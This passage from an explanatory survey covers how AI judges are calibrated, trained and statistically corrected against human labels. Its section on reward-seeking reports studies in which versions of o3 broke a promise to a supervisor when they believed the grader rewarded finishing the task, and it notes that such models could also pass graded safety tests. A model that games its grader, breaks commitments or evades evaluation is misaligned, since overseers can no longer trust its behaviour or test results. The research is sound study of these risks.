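The main method of van den Burg and colleagues leaves the prompt alone and translates the judge's labels into people's. Its inputs are the judge's label and the human label for each of about 100 items. A program writes every label as a row of zeros with a single 1, so that a 4 on a five-point scale becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). It stacks the judge's rows into a table Z and the human rows into a table Y. Then it looks for the weights W that bring Z × W as close as possible to Y:

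W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Here Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a tiny constant that makes the calculation possible even when the judge never uses one of the labels. For a new item, the program picks the human label with the largest weight in the row of W for the judge's label.

With labels in this form, the calculation amounts to counting. ZᵀZ holds the number of times the judge used each label, and ZᵀY the number of times each judge label coincided with each human label. Each weight is therefore a proportion, such as the share of the judge's 4s that people rated 3. The method replaces each judge label with the label people most often gave to the items the judge had labeled that way.

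Here is a made-up judge that never scores below 3, with human scores for the same 100 summaries:

| Judge's score | People give 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (20 summaries) | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 (50 summaries) | 2 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 (30 summaries) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 5 |

The weights for a judge's score of 4 are 0.04, 0.20, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.04, so every 4 becomes a 3. On these summaries, exact agreement rises from 34% to 53%. The translation can change or merge the judge's scores, but it can't separate two summaries that the judge scored alike. Because the judge used only three scores, the translated scale also has only three. No summary can receive a 1, although people gave seven of them that score.

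Van den Burg and colleagues tested the method on 29 tasks, nearly all from JUDGE-BENCH. They fitted the weights on 100 labelled items per task and tested them on 300 others. For smaller datasets, they used a quarter of the items for fitting and the rest for testing. They repeated this with ten random splits. On one medical task, one or two labelled items per category were enough for a large improvement.

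The paper reports an average improvement of 142%, measured relative to each judge's accuracy before the adjustment. On the medical task, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 79.9%, which counts as an improvement of about 1,320%. That task and SummEval fluency together account for almost 90% of the sum of Claude's relative improvements over the 29 tasks. Claude's average accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, its median relative improvement was about 7%, and its accuracy fell on four tasks.

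Even the large gains may not reflect better judging. On SummEval fluency, the three judges are very different models, yet their accuracy rose from below 5% to about 80%, and they finished within 0.6 points of one another. This is probably because most summaries had the same human score and the translation assigned that score to nearly all of them. Such a judge would have high accuracy but a kappa close to zero.

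### Correcting confidence within groups

A single translation also treats all answers with the same label alike, even if the judge is too generous to long answers and too harsh on short ones. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which corrects the judge differently for different groups of answers.

The judge compares two answers and states its confidence that a person would prefer the first. If people prefer the first answer in 80% of the pairs for which the judge states 80%, its confidence is calibrated at that level. Calibration over all pairs can still hide errors, as in this made-up example:

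| Pairs with a stated confidence of 80% | People prefer the first answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer (100 pairs) | 65% | −15 points |
| First answer is shorter (100 pairs) | 95% | +15 points |
| All 200 pairs | 80% | 0 |

Multicalibration requires stated confidence to match the human preference rate, within a small tolerance, in every identified group and at every level of confidence. The paper defines the judge's bias for a group as its largest gap in any band of confidence:

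bias = largest value, over all bands, of |average of (Y − f)|

Y is 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and f is the judge's stated confidence.

In its classical form, multicalibration repeatedly finds a group and a band in which the gap exceeds the tolerance, and shifts the confidence there to close it. In the example, the update lowers the confidence from 80% to 65% for pairs whose first answer is longer. The average squared error for these pairs, (Y − f)², falls from 0.25 to 0.2275, a reduction equal to the square of the 0.15 gap. Closing one gap may reopen another because groups overlap. For example, a pair can have a longer first answer that also comes from the judge's own model family. The program therefore keeps searching until no gap exceeds the tolerance. The search must end because every update lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero.

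CaLLM uses a program that searches for the groups automatically. The program receives the judge's stated confidence and a short list of numbers that encodes how the two answers differ. The researchers prove a limit on the remaining bias even for groups that nobody named, but the limit is tight only if those numbers capture enough about the group or about the judge's errors in it. A team that already suspects a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can add the relevant group explicitly. The limit for that group then depends only on the tolerance, the spread of the judge's confidence and the group's size, and it is looser for rare groups.

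A second result is that accuracy is certain to rise if the expected gain on all changed verdicts exceeds the calibration error that the tolerance still allows. A verdict changes only when the correction moves the judge's confidence across 50%. If confidence in the first answer moves from 45% to 60%, and people prefer the first answer in 60% of such pairs, the new verdict is right 60% of the time and the old one was right 40%, a gain of 20 points on those pairs.

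The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. They fitted the correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts and keeping all pairs for the same question together. They also tried Platt scaling, an older method that fits one curve from stated confidence to human preference for all pairs alike. This is the percentage of human preferences the judge predicted correctly:

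| Dataset | Pairs | Unadjusted | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety-related questions) | 73,900 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 53,800 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| PPE (user votes in several languages) | 10,200 | 64 | 65 | 67 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86 | 88 | 93 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79 | 80 | 81 |

(RewardBench's labels are verified verdicts on correctness instead of votes.)

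CaLLM also reduced bias. On the PKU questions, the calibration error for groups defined by length fell from 22.5% to 5.6%, and to 2.8% when the researchers named the groups. On MT-Bench, it fell only from 16.2% to 13.5%. The roughly 570 pairs used for fitting were probably too few, because a correction that has to work in many groups needs labels in each. The lookup method needs far fewer labels because it estimates only a few shares.

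Some of CaLLM's gain in accuracy may come from learning which kinds of answer people choose in a given dataset, rather than from removing bias. It can learn this, much as a small second judge would, because it receives information about the two texts, whereas Platt scaling uses only the judge's confidence. This still helps a team predict those people's choices, but it makes the result more dependent on the dataset.

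### What an adjustment learns

All of these corrections bring the judge's ratings closer to those of whoever supplied the labels. In the medical task, the labels came from a professional nurse, who often marked a question "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". The translation raised agreement by changing the models' "non-serious" to "not medical", but it would make the same change for a question about a real but minor ailment. The ratings from SummEval's two panels were almost unrelated, so a correction fitted to one panel could not be expected to help with the other.

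The criterion also matters. Each PKU pair has one human label for the more helpful answer and another for the safer one. The CaLLM test used the helpfulness label, so its correction brings the judge closer to people's views on helpfulness but may not do so for safety. Multicalibration targets human choices, so if people choose longer answers because they look impressive, it preserves that preference too.

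Whether a correction works on new material depends on how similar that material is to what the correction was fitted on. Van den Burg and colleagues fitted a translation on the coherence of GPT-3's reasoning in one dataset and applied it to three others with the same criterion and scale. All three judges did better with it than without it. The researchers describe the results as only slightly worse than those of a translation fitted to each dataset. That is fair for Claude and Llama, but Mixtral's results were 9 to 11 points worse.

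The story judge with the carefully chosen examples did much worse. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* applied it to 60 new pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and one from an older or simpler model. Seven students read the same pairs. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the pairs, while the students gave those stories 55% of their votes.

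These two figures don't by themselves prove the judge wrong. If four of the seven students had preferred the reasoning model in every pair, it would have received 57% of the votes, and a judge that followed the majority would have chosen it all 60 times. The evidence is clearer in the 20 pairs from the company DeepSeek. The students gave the reasoning model 43% of their votes there, but the judge chose it 19 times and agreed with the students in only 30% of pairs.

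The students also disagreed widely among themselves, with an average alpha of 0.07, so no judge could have matched them closely. That doesn't explain why the judge's errors went almost entirely in one direction. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may be part of the reason, but sentence length hardly differed within the DeepSeek pairs, so it can't explain the results there. The original 97 stories included work by people and by much weaker models, and they varied greatly in quality. A judge could rank those well without being able to tell which of two polished stories readers would prefer.

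A judge can even be corrected to use each score as often as people do and still give the high scores to different texts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested such a correction, which uses the overall shares of human scores instead of pairing labels item by item:

new probability of a score ∝ judge's probability × (share of that score among people / share among the judge's scores)

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives scores of 3 and 4 equal probability for one summary, but in general gives 4 twice as often as people do and 3 half as often. The correction doubles the weight of the 3 and halves that of the 4, so after scaling the probabilities are 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 4.

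This adjustment reduced the average distance from the human score on the coherence of stories from 1.62 to 1.16 points, which is still large. On SummEval, the distance rose from 0.78 to 0.86. If the judge had differed from people only by scoring higher or lower overall, the adjustment should have removed most of the error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judges had different standards for what deserves a given score. Changing how often a judge uses each score does not change those standards.

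## Tests of judges trained on human preferences, and of models trained on judges

Some developers can train their judge instead of adjusting its prompt or its verdicts. Training changes the judge's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show an existing language model thousands of completed evaluations, each containing a question, one or two answers and a verdict, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make that verdict more probable. The resulting judge depends heavily on who wrote the verdicts.

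### Judges that learned from GPT-4

Human verdicts are expensive, so several early developers used verdicts from a stronger model instead. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions and instructions, gathered answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. GPT-4 then scored both answers in each pair and generated an explanation for the scores. The researchers used 100,000 of these examples to train Vicuna, an open chatbot, in three sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters.

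They also varied the examples to prevent known errors. To counter the effect of answer order, they added copies with the two answers swapped and GPT-4's scores swapped to match. They included a reference answer in only some examples, because judges trained only with references did poorly when tested without them, and vice versa.

JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgements and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. This figure measures agreement with GPT-4, not with people. Zhu and colleagues write that it surpasses agreement between people, which was at most 82% on MT-Bench, but the two figures come from different answers. GPT-4's scores and judgements also changed for most pairs when it was given a reference answer, so a judge that copied one set perfectly would have contradicted the other.

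Prometheus, another judge from 2023, relied on GPT-4 even more. It scores one answer at a time against a criterion that the user supplies. GPT-4 produced the training questions, the answers and the scores, as Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Prometheus learned GPT-4's particular way of scoring so closely that, on a test with GPT-4's labels, it had a correlation of 0.86 with them, compared with 0.74 for a newer version of GPT-4.

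### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar tasks

Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Besides JudgeLM and Prometheus, they included PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts, and Auto-J, which learned from human preferences. The first three columns show the percentage of correct choices between two answers, and the last shows the correlation with the labelled scores:

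| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82% | 68% | 45% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66% | 69% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 78% | 72% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54% | 45% | 48% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 57% | 0.74 |

For the first three tests, Prometheus scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. When Prometheus chose between two answers directly, it was right only 25% of the time on the JudgeLM test.

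GPT-4 labeled the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, and people labeled the other two. The judge trained for each test came within 2 points of GPT-4 or beat it on the tests GPT-4 labeled, but trailed it by 7 and 3 points on the tests people labeled. The fine-tuned judges therefore looked strongest when the task was to reproduce GPT-4's opinions.

They were also easy to mislead. On each of the four LLMBar subsets with attractive wrong answers, all four judges did worse than guessing, while GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of pairs.

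Changing the judges' instructions had little effect. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to check answers only for factual accuracy, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 60% under its usual general prompt. Prometheus also did about as well on accuracy and toxicity with its original prompt as with one written for the criterion. A newspaper that revised its rubric might therefore get almost the same verdicts.

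Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the language models into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version, to assign labels without writing text. It scored 81% on the JudgeLM test, one point less than JudgeLM, and did about as well as the specialised judges on two of the other three tests. This supports their conclusion for small models from 2023 that learned one narrow task. Larger models with more varied training could behave differently.

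A specialised judge can still save money on familiar cases. The researchers estimated each judge's confidence from how strongly its probabilities favoured particular words, and sent the half of the items with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average score from 70% to 78%, compared with 79% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested sending the lowest-confidence cases to people instead, but did not test this.

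### Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts

Supervised training teaches a judge to copy a verdict and often the reasons for it. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning. It reasons about the same pair of answers several times, reaching a verdict each time, and a program rewards the correct verdicts. The program then adjusts the judge's weights to make reasoning with an above-average reward more likely.

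Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used this reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict is correct, 0 otherwise

This requires pairs with a known winner. The researchers used 22,000 constructed pairs, so they needed no human verdicts. In 5,000 pairs, one answer to a maths problem reached the right result and the other did not. The other 17,000 started from users' requests to chatbots. A model altered each request and answered the altered version, and this reply counted as the worse answer to the original request. For example, if the request was to summarise an article about a bridge closure, the worse answer might describe the bridge's history.

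These are results for Llama 3.3 70B before and after the training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| JudgeBench, correct in both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| RM-Bench, subtle errors and misleading style | 69.5% | 82.7% |

The judge became much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people choose. That fits the training data, which contained many failed answers but no examples of people choosing between two good ones. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did improve at predicting human votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%, though it started only slightly above chance.

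Reinforcement learning also can't explain the whole gain. EvalPlanner, an earlier 70-billion-parameter judge, learned from the same pairs by a different method and reached 70.2% on PPE's correctness questions. The new method therefore accounts for perhaps 2.7 of the 7.2 points.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which the judge received only if it chose correctly in both orders of the answers. On the correctness questions, this reduced the share of the smaller judge's verdicts that changed with the order from 37% to 29%. Its accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. A version that scored each answer separately avoided order effects. It gave tied scores to 9% of the pairs and ranked 54% correctly, while the judge with the stricter reward was right in both orders for 44%.

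### Fitting a judge to one team's labels

A company may only need a judge that labels its own chatbot's replies as its staff would. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tried to achieve this without changing the judge's weights. A language model turns each piece of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The researchers placed 32 extra vectors in front of these:

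p1, p2, …, p32, e1, e2, …, en

Here e1 to en represent the rubric and the conversation. Training changes only p1 to p32, to make the judge more likely to give the same score as the human raters. A team can train a separate set of p1 to p32 for each criterion and store each set in a small file.

The data came from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations with shopping chatbots. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Janusko and colleagues trained on the rounded average ratings of 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941 others. The vectors raised agreement with the human ratings for all four open models on all three criteria. Qwen 3.5 9B, the best of the four, also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on every criterion, although those two models weren't trained on the human ratings. The researchers tried two ways of setting the starting vectors and reported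 whichever did better on the test set, so the results are slightly inflated.

Much of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. On the toxicity scale, 5 means that a reply is completely polite, which is easy to misread. Llama 3.1 8B's scores had an alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings, and reversing them would have raised alpha to 0.39. Replacing the short rubric with the longer guideline that the human raters had used raised alpha to 0.64. With the short rubric and the trained vectors, alpha averaged 0.75 over three training runs.

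The vectors captured more than the direction of the scale and the most common scores. The researchers applied the toxicity vectors to ToxiGen, a set of short texts unrelated to online shopping that people had rated for toxicity. Agreement improved for all four models, but the best alpha was 0.62 and the next best only 0.41.

Even a judge that copies a team's labels perfectly may not judge well. Suppose a newspaper's staff habitually give a low faithfulness score to any summary that omits the reporter's name, even though the omission doesn't make the summary less faithful to the article. The vectors would encode this habit, and agreement on held-out summaries would rise because the same staff had labelled those too. An editor could find and remove such a rule in a written rubric, but nobody can read it in the vectors, which are 32 lists of numbers. Janusko and colleagues say their experiments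 can't separate what the vectors encode about the task from what they encode about the raters' habits.

### From preferences to rewards

Developers also use judges to train other models. The model in training writes several answers, the judge scores them, and a program makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it to pairs in which people have chosen the better answer, using this formula:

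P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change it. A reward of 2 therefore does not mean that an answer is good enough to use. A developer also can't tell from the reward whether an answer scored well because it was accurate or because it was long.

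A rubric makes the reasons visible. In the simplest version, a judge checks each criterion and a program adds up the points:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points available

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for faithfulness to the article, 2 for covering the main point and 1 for staying under 60 words. A short summary that reports the bridge closure but says "six months" instead of "six weeks" earns 3 of 6 points, a reward of 0.5. If an unfaithful summary should never earn half the reward, the developer has to change the weights or make faithfulness a condition for earning any points.

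*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates a new rubric for each pair of answers. To create training examples, a model first compares the preferred and rejected answers in a pair from the preference data, and quotes the passages that show how they differ. A large model then turns these differences into a short list of criteria. The researchers keep the list only if a judge that follows it chooses the preferred answer. They use 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write rubrics, and another 3,000 to train a judge to apply them.

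Even without the second step, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with these rubrics chose correctly in 81% of the hardest RM-Bench pairs, compared with 45% for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that returns only a number. On RewardBench, however, INF-ORM scored higher, with 95% to the smaller model's 90%.

Liu, Yan and colleagues argue that earlier rubrics were too long. Most of those they examined had at least seven criteria, and removing one or two and retraining lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But they measured this on fixed pairs, and a criterion that makes no difference there may matter when a model is being trained. For example, if none of the summaries in the pairs contains an invented quotation, a rule against inventing quotations never decides a comparison, but the rule becomes necessary once a model in training starts to invent them.

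### Why a good match may not survive training

Agreement studies test judges on answers that already exist. A model being trained on a judge's scores keeps writing new answers, and if the judge overrates one kind, the model learns to write more of it.

In a made-up example, 1% of a model's summaries have a feature that makes the judge pass them although readers would fail them. The judge is right about all the others. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.1:

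| Rounds of training | Summaries with the feature | Judge's agreement with readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 25 | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 54% | 46% |
| 75 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The judge has not changed, but its 99% agreement applied to the kind of summary that the model has almost stopped writing. Only new human labels on the model's current summaries would reveal the problem. The trivia study found a similar weakness before anyone had trained a model against its judge, which passed many replies consisting only of "Yes" or "Sure".

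The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea from population genetics to real training runs. Its predictions of how common a behaviour becomes use two quantities, the behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. Together they predicted the changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. The report also gives a formula for the speed at which the reward itself rises:

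rate of increase = learning constant × standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers

If all the answers earn the same reward, training cannot favour one over another. With the constant fitted on a single run, the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. Changes to the reward also accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall, which suggests that developers can reverse a rise in misbehaviour once they notice it.

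Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a general theory of these changes. The theory quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want developers to be able to remove the cause of an unwanted trait, for example by correcting a judge whose errors make the trait more common.

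Training on a judge's scores can work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which a judge rewarded a model's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The model improved about as much as one trained with the answer key, while random rewards had no measurable effect. But the training lasted only 100 steps, and a model might take longer than that to learn to exploit a judge's errors. The researchers could also check the result against correct answers, which a team training a model to write better summaries would not have.

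### Models that learn to pursue the score

The made-up summariser repeats whatever earned a reward. A more capable model may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their "grader" is any automated process that scores a model's output, such as a judge model or a set of software tests.

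Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

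They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though they also said that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average. The researchers found little or no such trend when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers.

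These results come from unreleased versions of one model and may not apply to every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This is a single small attempt, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or how developers train it.

The variety of training tasks could be one reason for such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with habits that earn rewards without considering the grader. A habit that helps with one kind of task is reinforced only on that task, whereas working out what the grader wants can help with all of them. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety it can dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

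This would limit what developers can achieve by adding more tasks or more judges to training. A model that correctly predicts what each judge rewards scores as high as one that does what the developers intended, so training on those scores does not favor the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model may also do well on safety tests, because those have graders too. A team that trains a model on one judge and tests it with another could therefore get high scores from both without learning how the model behaves when nothing is grading it.

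## Statistical theory: how many human labels are still needed

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still help a team that only wants an overall figure, such as the share of a program's summaries that editors would approve. The judge supplies thousands of cheap verdicts, and the team uses a few human labels to estimate how far off those verdicts are on average. How much human work this saves depends on how the team combines the verdicts and the labels.

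Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 summaries from one program. A newspaper's editors then label 200 other summaries, picked at random from the same program's output, and the judge labels these too:

| | Editors pass | Editors fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The judge wrongly passes 28 summaries (14%) and wrongly fails 12 (6%), so its 70% is probably too high.

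### Correcting with error rates

The judge's true positive rate is the share of good summaries that it passes, here 112 of 124, or 90.3%. Its false positive rate is the share of bad summaries that it passes, 28 of 76, or 36.8%. Every pass comes from one of these two groups:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × true positive rate + (1 − true pass rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction:

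true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the newspaper, this is (0.700 − 0.368) / (0.903 − 0.368), or 0.62. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same equation holds for the share of comparisons that a system wins.

Without the correction, a judge overestimates the pass rates of weak systems and underestimates those of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the pass rate at which the judge switches from overestimating to underestimating, which is 79% for this judge. If the next version of the summariser had a true pass rate of 80% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would report just under 80%, and a real improvement of 18 points would look like less than 10.

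If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the newspaper's corrected estimate would have a 95% margin of error of ±1.7 percentage points. But the newspaper has to estimate those rates from 200 labels, and dividing by 0.535 nearly doubles any error in the numerator, so the margin grows to ±9.9 points. The editors would do better to ignore the judge and average their own 200 labels, which gives a margin of ±6.7 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores what they show directly about the pass rate.

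The correction requires more human labels when the judge is less accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate condition for the correction to reliably reduce bias. Under that condition, a judge that is right 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs requires about ten times as many human labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

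Another method doesn't need the two error rates. It starts from the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the small one, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

In the sample, the difference is 1 for the 12 summaries that the judge wrongly failed, −1 for the 28 that it wrongly passed and 0 for the rest. The average is −16/200, or −0.08, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for word-overlap measures such as BLEU, but the method improved efficiency by only about 10% because those measures were so weak.

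The editors' labels alone also give 0.62, because this sample happens to be typical. The judge helps when the sample is atypical. Suppose that, by luck, the 200 summaries had been better than usual, with the editors passing 134 and the judge 150. The editors' labels alone would then give 0.67. But the judge passed 75% of this sample and 70% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was better than the large set. The difference between the editors and the judge is still −16/200, so the corrected estimate remains 0.62.

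The precision of the estimate depends on its variance, which has one part for each set of items:

variance = variance of the judge's labels / 10,000 + variance of (human label − judge's label) / 200

The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.21/10,000 + 0.1936/200, or 0.00099. The variance of the editors' average alone is 0.2356/200, or 0.00118, which is 19% higher. With the correction, 200 human labels therefore give the same precision as about 238 without it.

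If the judge were very poor, the differences would vary more than the human labels do, and the correction would make the estimate less precise. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average avoids this:

best estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human average

The best weight λ depends mainly on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and here it is 0.59. For the lucky sample, the best estimate would be about 0.64, between 0.62 and 0.67. These are the results for the original sample:

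| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.70 | ±0.009 | (biased) |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.62 | ±0.067 | 200 |
| Error-rate correction, rates estimated from the sample | 0.62 | ±0.099 | 92 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.62 | ±0.062 | 238 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.62 | ±0.056 | 292 |

The judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but its interval excludes the estimate that every other method gives. More judge verdicts would shrink the margin without correcting the wrong estimate.

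### The limit of a twofold saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any correction of this kind can save. They first proved that, for pass/fail labels, no unbiased method that uses only these two sets of labels is more precise than the best-weighted version. Its gain has a ceiling:

largest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For the newspaper, ρ² is 0.32 and the ceiling is 1.47, so 200 human labels can never be worth more than about 294. With 10,000 verdicts from the judge, they are already worth 292, and a million more verdicts would add the equivalent of only two or three human labels.

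Their main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

The proof considers every way the judge's errors could be distributed and identifies the most favourable one. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about 10 answers. If the judge wrongly passes all 10 bad answers, it passes everything and its verdicts carry no information. In the best case, it catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Only half of the 20 answers it fails are then actually bad, and a person has to check which half. The gain here is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as both the model and the judge approach perfection.

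On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the possible gain was usually below 2, even when a strong model judged a somewhat weaker one. It exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail increased the gain a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was then slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

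The twofold limit does not apply to a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half as many can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four, and one with a tenth as many by up to a factor of 20. A judge can make fewer mistakes when a cheap, strong judge tests a small model, or when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The newspaper's judge, for example, errs on 20% of summaries, while the summariser fails on 38%. Its limit is 3.8, but its actual ceiling is only 1.47, so making fewer mistakes than the model does not guarantee a large saving.

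High agreement between a judge and humans doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose humans would pass 90% of a model's answers, and the judge passes a random 90%. The judge and humans agree on 82% of the answers, and the judge's pass rate is exactly right. But its verdicts save no human labels, because the team can't know that the pass rate is right without checking it against human labels.

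Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks the additional correct answers wrong and accepts the wrong answers it shares with each model, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85. When the evaluated model is right whenever the judge is, as here, human labels can correct the ranking, but the judge raises their value by at most 12.5%.

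Because the judge's bias can differ so much between systems, a team that compares nine summarisers can't reuse the correction from one for the others. It needs human labels for all nine, though the judge's scores can reduce the number needed for each.

### A test for replacing one person

Many teams would rather know whether they can stop asking people at all. The alternative annotator test, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the judge with individual members of a panel of at least three people who have labelled some of the same items, usually 50 to 100. The steps are:

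1. Leave out one person. For every item, calculate what share of the other people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
2. Count the items on which the judge was at least as close to the others as the person was, and the items on which the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
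3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The researchers suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the judge beats this person.
5. Repeat this for everyone on the panel, with a stricter standard of proof to allow for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

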